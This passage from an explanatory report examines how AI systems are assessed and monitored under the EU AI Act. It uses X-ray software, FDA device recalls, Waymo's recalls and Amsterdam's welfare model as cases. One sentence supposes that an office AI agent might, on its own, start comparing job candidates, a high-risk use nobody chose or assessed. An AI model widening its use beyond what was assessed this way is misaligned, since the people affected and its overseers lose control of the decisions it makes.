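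Suppose 100 kinds of situation can arise in a hospital, and the X-ray software's design domain and abilities both cover the same 95. The deployment risk is then (100 − 95) + 100/95, or about 6.05. This figure has several problems.

The first part counts kinds of situation, not how often each occurs. The table compares two hospitals with 10,000 patients each, assuming the software fails on 10% of patients in the five situations it doesn't cover.

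| | Hospital where the five are rare | Hospital where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the five situations | 0.1% | 20% |
| Number of patients | 10 | 2,000 |
| Gap according to the formula | 5 | 5 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 200 |

The second part is a ratio, which equals 1 when coverage is complete. A system with complete coverage therefore has a deployment risk of 0 + 1 = 1, although a reader would expect 0.

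Adding a ratio to a difference also makes the total depend on the unit. If the team measures domains as shares instead of counts, the 6.05 becomes 0.05 + 1.05 = 1.10. If coverage then falls from 95 situations to 90, the risk nearly doubles when measured in counts, from 6.05 to 11.11, but rises by only about a tenth when measured in shares, from 1.10 to 1.21.

Finally, Stettinger and colleagues add all the residual risks. If the team drew the boundary from the inside and its tests covered the whole design domain, the boundary gap and the deployment gap are the same five situations, so adding the risks counts those situations twice.

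A usable figure would need three quantities for each situation: how often it occurs, how likely the system is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure does. Multiplying the three and adding up the results gives the expected harm. The sum has to include the 95 covered situations, because a system can fail in those too. Stettinger and colleagues cite a vehicle safety standard that defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but their formulas include neither probability nor severity. In one passage they more accurately call the residual risks "qualitative measures".

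The framework is more useful for stating limits and checking that they are met. A hospital can understand a restriction such as "adults, standing, fixed machine, no chest drain", and a computer can partly check it, since image files often record the type of machine and the patient's position. When a patient falls outside the limits, the software can withhold its score and leave the image to a doctor. Stettinger and colleagues describe the equivalent for a car, which is stopping itself safely. An operator can also narrow the software's use, for instance by excluding images from portable machines.

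None of this requires the formulas; monitoring only requires knowing whether the current conditions are inside the limits. Stettinger and colleagues do not apply their process to a real system, and they say their method for estimating the probability of failures inside the design domain needs further work to validate it.

### What a test without failures can support

A standard piece of statistics shows how much a clean test result is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

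(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the test.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Too few trials for the approximation |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

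In the framework above, Stettinger and colleagues describe coverage as the share of possible scenarios that the team has tested. But as the first row shows, a single successful run in a scenario is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. To show that the rate is below 1% in each of 100 kinds of situation, the team would need about 300 trials of each without a failure, or 30,000 in all.

If the system fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The bound is also too low if the trials are not independent. Three hundred images of 100 patients contain less information than 300 images of different patients, because software that detects a collapsed lung in one image will probably detect it in another image of the same person.

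Above all, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose a maker tests its X-ray software on 300 collapsed lungs from hospital A and the software finds every one. If hospital B then uses the software in its emergency department, where hardly any patients have a chest drain yet and staff often use a portable X-ray machine, the bound may not hold.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | Number | Missed | Upper bound on the share missed |
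|---|---|---|---|
| All, at hospital A | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| With a drain | 240 | 0 | 1.25% |
| Without a drain | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Without a drain, on a portable machine | 0 | – | None |

The maker can truthfully report a bound of 1%, but the relevant bound for most of hospital B's patients is 5% at best. The test provides no bound for patients on the portable machine, so nobody has shown that the software works well on them, although it may.

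Hospital B could run its own test before relying on the software. If it sees two untreated collapsed lungs a week, collecting 300 new cases would take almost three years. It would do better to have a radiologist pick out untreated cases from stored images and run the software on those. Even with only 60 cases from the portable machine, if the software missed none, the hospital could put an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate, where it now has no bound.

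### When does a change require a new assessment?

The AI Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, and the provider must repeat the conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose.

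CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Some members supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says its authors are independent.

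CERRE illustrates the difficulty with an invented retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated it |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear; it now affects more kinds of applicant |
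| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear; accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the settings | Unclear; no code or training data has changed, but the risks may have |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it also becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. A personnel department could make such a change without realising that the retailer had taken on these duties.

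CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical devices already does for software. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

Whether an assessment still holds depends largely on how broadly the provider first described the system. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment leaves fewer later changes unforeseen. A maker that describes its software as suitable for "adult chest X-rays" can sell it to hospital B without changing the software's purpose. Extending the software to the portable machine would be harder if the description specified "adults without a chest drain, at a fixed machine". The broad description should require broader evidence, but the assessor may not ask for it, as earlier sections showed.

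Moving the software to hospital B also shows a limit of the legal definition, which concerns changes to the system. The code and stated purpose stay the same, but the patients and the machine are different, and this can matter more than many software updates.

### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

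The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

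- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each update must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

This is a sensible way to let developers correct a model without months of delay, and it makes them set the test before seeing the result. But a plan can repeat a mistake in the original assessment with every update. Suppose the X-ray maker's plan allows any retrained version that finds at least as many collapsed lungs overall as the previous version. The table starts from the invented test set in an earlier section.

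| Patients | Collapsed lungs | Found before the update | Found after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 160 | 152 (95%) | 158 (99%) |
| Without a drain | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 176 (88%) | 178 (89%) |

The update meets the criterion but makes the software worse for the patients who most need it. A plan that set a separate minimum for untreated patients would block the update. Assessors should therefore look closely at which groups a plan's criteria cover, since the individual updates may get no review from outside the company.

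Listing every acceptable change years ahead is also hard. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers it practically impossible, especially for generative AI, and warns that vague rules may tempt providers to avoid reassessment.

### Monitoring after release

Because an assessment cannot cover everything that may change later, Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems for as long as people use them. Providers must collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, to evaluate whether the systems still comply. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

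The details of these plans are still missing. The Commission was due to set out a template by February 2026, but according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on that year's amendment, it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The starting date is also confusing. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of regulation, lists the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices. That is two years before the requirements for those products apply. If this reading is right, it is unclear what a manufacturer should check compliance against in the meantime.

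A hospital can monitor the software's inputs or the accuracy of its results, and inputs are easier to monitor. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain but only 10% of those at hospital B do, the test evidence no longer applies there. The hospital can discover this by reviewing a few dozen cases, without waiting for the software to miss a collapsed lung.

Measuring the software's accuracy requires knowing the correct diagnosis for each patient, including those for whom it raised no alarm. Doctors routinely check alarms, so they find false ones quickly. A missed collapsed lung is recorded as a miss only if a doctor later finds it and somebody connects it with the earlier image. A monitoring plan that relies on complaints will therefore undercount misses. A radiologist can re-read a random sample of the images without alarms to estimate how many were missed, but the sample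 must be large because few of those images show a collapsed lung.

Monitoring each product separately can also miss faults that arise between products. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic.
- System C also uses it, to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards.
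- System D uses system C's output to help allocate beds.

The vendor of system A recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But systems B and C were tested with the old scores, and the new ones mean something slightly different. If 200 of 1,000 patients move from "high risk" to "low risk", system C will alert a nurse about them only when their readings are worse than before. Its alarms may then come too late, even though system C itself has not changed.

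Each vendor could show that its own product conforms, but only the hospital sees the whole chain, and it may not know that the update has happened. As a practical safeguard, vendors could announce updates that shift the distribution of their scores, and the hospital could rerun a fixed set of past cases through all four systems before accepting such an update.

### When are two systems the same?

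Rules about modified systems assume that someone can tell when a system is no longer the one that passed assessment. Ferrario examines this assumption, asking separately whether a system remains the same over time and whether two systems in use at the same time, such as two copies or two versions under different brand names, count as the same.

According to Ferrario, the Act answers the first question. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring compares the system with it, and a substantial modification marks the start of a new system. The Act has no test for the second question. Some product laws have something close to one, such as EU medical device law, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from an equivalent device. But these rules compare whole products, and no product law covers software such as a CV screener.

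If a CV screener turns out to reject qualified women, an authority has to decide whether the finding also applies to another company's product that has a different name but uses the same model.

Ferrario proposes to identify an AI system by three things:

1. **Its function**, which is what the system is technically for.
2. **Its trustworthiness profile**, the set of commitments it has to meet in its context, for example on accuracy, fairness and transparency. A document called a contract states how, and how far, the system will meet each commitment over time.
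3. **Its trustworthiness level**, a single score that summarises how well it is meeting them at a given moment.

Two systems are the same at a given time if all three match, and one system remains the same over time if all three stay the same. To keep tiny fluctuations from making it count as a new system every day, Ferrario suggests dividing the scores into a few broad levels and considering reassessment only when the system moves from one level to another.

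For the X-ray software, this test gives a different result from the rule on substantial modifications. Suppose the software finds 95% of collapsed lungs at hospital A and 70% at hospital B, and these figures fall in different levels. For the purpose of comparing evidence, the two copies would count as different systems even though their code is identical, so hospital A's results would not carry over to hospital B. But applying the test requires measuring performance at both hospitals in the same way, and hospital B would then already know how well the software works there.

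The single score is a weakness because it can hide a decline in safety. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one quality could be tolerable if the others remain high, so good results on transparency or speed can offset worse safety. Graydon and Holloway found the same kind of masking in methods for scoring assurance cases. Separate minimums for the most important qualities would prevent this but would require more frequent reassessment.

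Nobody has tried the proposal on a real system, and Ferrario describes it as a conceptual contribution, not a validated procedure. The contracts have no standard template yet, and each designer would choose the measures and weights. Still, writing down each commitment with its measure and limit would be useful whether or not anyone adopts the theory of identity behind the proposal.

### Continuous assurance of AI agents

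AI agents are systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. They make the problem of change much harder because an organisation may run many of them, each for only a few seconds, with tools and instructions that vary from task to task. An auditor who takes weeks to review documents cannot examine each agent individually.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose to assess such systems continuously, as companies already do with the security of their computer networks. The method works as follows:

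1. Managers state a claim about the system, such as that it protects confidential data.
2. The team divides the claim into objectives, lists the risks to each, and links every risk to automatic tests that report success or failure.
3. It gives each item a weight and a minimum success rate.
4. Software collects the test results, calculates a weighted average at each level, and compares it with the minimum.
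5. The score for the main claim produces a green, amber or red status, and the calculation repeats on a schedule or after an event.

The worked example concerns the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent that answers questions about company policy. The claim is that both maintain "data protection and adversarial resistance", where adversarial resistance means resistance to people who try to manipulate them. The minimum is 80% for each branch and for the claim as a whole.

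| Branch | Weight | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 0.6 | 85% | Pass |
| Resistance to manipulation | 0.4 | 77% | Fail |
| Whole claim | – | 81.8% | "Green with Exceptions" |

The claim is that the system has both properties, yet its status is green although the system fails on one of them. In the test behind the low score, an automated attack succeeded in three of ten attempts. The overall status would still have been green even if the attack had succeeded in 39% of attempts, with the other results unchanged. A claim that joins two properties with "and" should pass only if both properties pass, and an average does not ensure this.

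Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, so they keep the failed branch visible as an exception and require the company to fix it. That helps if managers read the exceptions, but a manager who watches the status of several hundred agents on one screen may look only at the colours.

The quality of the tests also matters. Several tests in the example check whether a protective setting is switched on, which is easy to automate but does not show that the protection works. Lupo and colleagues do not cover the reliability of the tests in their method.

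The company in the example is fictitious, so the example is not a trial. Lupo and colleagues also scored 13 existing frameworks, among them ALTAI and Z-Inspection, from 0 to 5 on their readiness for continuous assurance. None reached level 4 in all three areas they examined, while their own method did. They designed the scale themselves and list this as a possible source of bias. They have not compared the faults continuous assurance finds with those a periodic audit would find.

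Frequent testing is valuable for properties that change quickly, such as access rights or resistance to a newly discovered attack, but it reveals little about conditions the tests leave out. If the X-ray company scored its software every night on the same mixed set of images, it would get 0.87 each time without learning how well the software works on untreated patients.

It may even be unclear what tests of a general-purpose agent should cover. CERRE gives the example of an assistant that a company licenses for all its staff. Personnel officers first ask it to summarise CVs, and some later have it compare candidates. An agent with access to the company's systems might take that step on its own while carrying out a broader task, and so contribute to a high-risk use that nobody chose or assessed. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case. A company could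 at least log the kinds of task its agents perform and block those it has not assessed, which would apply the idea of a design domain to office work.

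## What went wrong with AI systems that had passed an assessment?

Manufacturers have recalled AI medical devices that the US regulator had cleared. Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, although the company had a safety case and outside auditors had approved how it was managed. Amsterdam carefully tested a welfare model for bias and then found it biased in live use. Better tests could probably have caught at least some of these faults. None of the systems had gone through the AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk AI, which is not yet required.

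### What a failure after approval can show

When an AI system fails after passing an assessment, the assessors missed the fault only if it existed at the time of the assessment and they had not knowingly accepted it. A later software update may have introduced the fault, or the assessors may have known about the risk and considered it small enough to accept.

Failures found after approval cannot show what share of faults an assessment catches, because the total number of faults is unknown. Companies seldom publish how many faults their assessors caught before approval, and nobody knows how many remain hidden. For example, two assessments could each be followed by five public failures even if one had caught many more faults than the other.

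| | Assessment A | Assessment B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before approval | 45 | 5 |
| Faults that came to light afterwards | 5 | 5 |
| Faults still hidden | 0 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

People find more faults when a system is widely used and somebody checks its results. X-ray software with the drain fault might never appear in a recall database, so a low number of recalls can mean either good products or poor monitoring. Individual cases are more informative because they can show how a particular fault got past one kind of assessment.

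### Recalls of AI medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but does not need a prospective study of whether the new one works clinically, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

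*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had at least one recall. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the product in use. The study reports 182 recall events, counting each recall once for every device it covers.

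Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Faults that appear this early probably existed when the FDA cleared the device, although an update could have introduced some of them.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more customers to report problems and more staff to investigate them. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's figures.

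A later study found a weaker link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
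| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices with no information about a study as for devices with that information, but other features of the devices explain some of the difference. For example, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices without study information. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers nevertheless call missing information one of the most significant factors, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

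The adjustment may also have hidden part of a real effect, because the model controls for safety problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to safety problems and those problems lead to recalls, holding the problems constant removes some of the link between poor testing and recalls.

It is uncertain whether clinical studies would have caught the faults behind these recalls. The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when a device is used in a different setting from the original one. A trial in several hospitals might reveal that staff use a device in an unexpected way, which a test on stored images can't do.

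The clinical studies that did exist often gave little information about patient subgroups. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the recall data for the later study, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only one of those 13 gave information by sex, and two by age. A study that does not separate men from women is unlikely to separate patients with and without a chest drain.

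### Radiology products in Europe

The European evidence instead concerns what outsiders can learn about approved products. A notified body normally examines diagnostic software before the software can carry the CE marking.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documentation of the 14 available AI radiology products in class IIb, one of the higher risk classes for medical devices. The researchers searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limits on use. Each answer scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing. The median product earned 16 of the 55 points, or 29.1%, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Information about training data and the limits on a product's use was often missing.

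The researchers designed the questions themselves. A low score does not mean that a product is unsafe or that its notified body had equally little information, since the body may have seen a full technical file. But a hospital that wants to know whether the test images came from untreated patients would often find no public answer, and independent researchers would not know where to look for a fault.

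Published studies could fill part of this gap. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. That count is now old, and a follow-up, also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covered 173 products and included papers up to March 2023. It sorted the papers by whether they tested accuracy, effects on clinical decisions and patients, or effects on society and costs. A product with a published paper on its accuracy may have no evidence that patients benefit. That paper could also report a single overall score, like the 0.87 that concealed the drain fault.

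Some European evidence of faults in service comes from safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 separate notices about 39 of the 903 devices on the US list. A notice can concern anything from a labelling error to a malfunctioning algorithm, so these figures do not show how many serious faults notified bodies missed.

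### Waymo's safety case and its audit

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Its published approach to building a safety case is meant to limit confirmation bias. Slides by Victor (2021) describe how the company approves new software. Before a release, staff from many departments compare the software's performance with targets set in advance for each test method. They then advise Waymo's Safety Board, which makes the final decision. After release, the company monitors the cars in use.

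Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited the programme that produces its safety case and its remote assistance programme, in which people supply information to cars. The trade site EVMagz reports that the auditors found Waymo's safety framework in line with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

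An audit against such standards mainly examines how a company builds and maintains its argument. It can reveal that nobody reviews the evidence or that a claim has no support, but it does not include a road test of each software release. A company can therefore pass the audit and still release software with a new fault.

The table lists the main faults that led to recalls during and after the audit.

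| Fault | Known events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | 19 illegal passings reported by one school district in 2025 | Software update in November 2025, followed by a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| A car drove into floodwater on a faster road | One in April 2026 | Restrictions on driving and a recall |
| Cars entered freeway construction zones | 13 in April and May 2026 | Recall of 3,871 vehicles and a software update in June |
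| Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 11 from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Recall of 4,488 vehicles; no freeway driving until there is a fix |
| A car handled an officer's hand signals badly | One collision | Software update completed on 6 November 2026, followed by a recall |

### The school bus fault

In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo filed a report explaining what went wrong, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

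The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release.

The first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo says that its monitoring detected it and that its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. By then the problem was public. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about a 22 September incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault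 and of no collisions.

A better test could probably have caught this fault before release. The law states what a car must do around a school bus, so simulated encounters are easy to score. Waymo could have run every new release through many of them, including long waits with traffic building up behind the car. Shorter simulations might have ended before the car started to move.

The update did not stop the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo described software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the update took until 17 November, but that does not explain later violations. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy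 had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

One later event had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

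No update to the prediction software could have prevented that error. A separate test of the human assistants might have shown how often it occurs. Waymo could show them recordings of buses with and without active signals and count the wrong answers. TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme only months earlier, but a programme can meet a standard even if its staff sometimes make mistakes.

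### Construction zones and closed lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Four weeks later, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the recall filing, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

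Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident that week, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

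California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the department cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too.

The spring events are the most convincing example of a fault that an assessment should have caught, because roadworks are common and a company preparing cars for freeways would expect to meet them. The autumn events are harder to judge, because the June repair may have failed or the new closures may have triggered a different software fault. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. In either case, the company would have needed to test the repair on many layouts of cones, signs and lanes, because testing only at the Phoenix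 and Bay Area sites would show only that the cars could handle those sites.

### Did the safety case miss these faults or accept them?

Waymo has had a few recalls, but the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. This is the company's own figure, but the difference is far too large to dismiss because of the recalls.

The crash figure can miss the kind of dangerous behaviour that led to the recalls. A car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing does not add to the number of crashes, however dangerous the habit is. Waymo says the 11 incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions. By the calculation in the previous section, that record is compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident. The true risk may be much lower, but 11 incidents are too few to show that. The overall crash rate also averages over a great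 deal of ordinary driving, so it can hide a higher risk in unusual situations, just as an AUC for all patients hides the results for untreated ones.

Waymo seems to have missed the school bus fault at first and then accepted the risk for a short time. Its engineers had to search for the cause in October, which suggests that nobody had identified the behaviour when the company approved the August release. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to issue a repair outside the normal schedule and began a comparative risk analysis. The cars kept driving while Waymo rolled out the update, and the last known citation is dated 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service. Waymo said the repaired cars did better than human drivers around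 school buses.

The comparison with human drivers is reasonable in principle, and the January incident gives it some support. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, one of Waymo's and five ordinary passenger cars. But the comparison also requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. Passing 20 would be a violation rate of 0.2% if they met 10,000, but 4% if they met only 500. The number of known violations also depends on cameras like those on the Austin bus, which record passing cars, so a district without them would probably report fewer incidents.

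The flooding case is closer to a risk that somebody had accepted in advance. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. The sensors had worked, but the car's response was the problem. Engineers may have judged beforehand that slowing down was enough. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident.

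The assessment probably missed the hazard behind the first freeway incident in Phoenix. After 20 April the company knew that its cars could enter freeway construction zones, so any freeway driving it allowed before a repair involved a known risk, unless it believed the problem was limited to Phoenix. To find out what went wrong, an outsider would need to see which targets the company had set for school buses and lane closures before each release, and how the software scored on them. If the company had set no target for a hazard, the assessment missed it. If the software met the target, the company had set it too low or tested the wrong situations.

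### Amsterdam's welfare model before the pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can request bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real errors and avoid bias.

The assessment of Smart Check was unusually thorough. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the system in a public register of algorithms, lists impact assessments on data protection, human rights and AI, as well as a quick security scan. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

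The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, disagreed. Its objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex and nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports this first version's results on four measures of fairness. For that investigation, the city shared its code and ran tests on its own data.

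| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without a problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

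To correct the serious bias that the test had found, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted an investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who had not, it did the reverse. The correction appeared to work, as the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

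### What the live pilot found

In a pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the retrained model. This time, applicants could face a real investigation.

| | What earlier tests had shown or the city expected | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch applicants more likely |
| Sex | Men more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women 22% more likely |
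| Number of investigations | Fewer | More |
| Finding applications with real problems | Better than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |

The city stopped the project in November 2023. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports offers a convincing explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. To see how much this difference matters, suppose a hypothetical model flags 60% of the applications that have a problem and 30% of those that don't.

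| | 500 of 1,000 applications have a problem | 70 of 1,000 have a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 13% |

The model is the same in both columns. The city could have noticed the mismatch before the pilot by comparing the two percentages. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged. The Participation Council had made a related point when it objected that fraud was rare.

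The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. In an invented example, if the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Chance could also partly explain the equal results before the pilot. The city could have asked for enough cases to measure the gap reliably, and run the retrained model on new applications without acting on the results until it had that many.

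Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that the repair might leave other groups worse off. Lighthouse Reports found that, among applicants whose applications had no problem, the first model was more likely to flag full-time parents than people without children, and that the repair for nationality widened the gap. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. As with the chest drain, the test was sound but left out the group that mattered. Here the label already existed, so the city could have found the problem before the pilot by adding parents to the groups it compared.

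## Does it matter who assesses, who pays and whether anyone checks?

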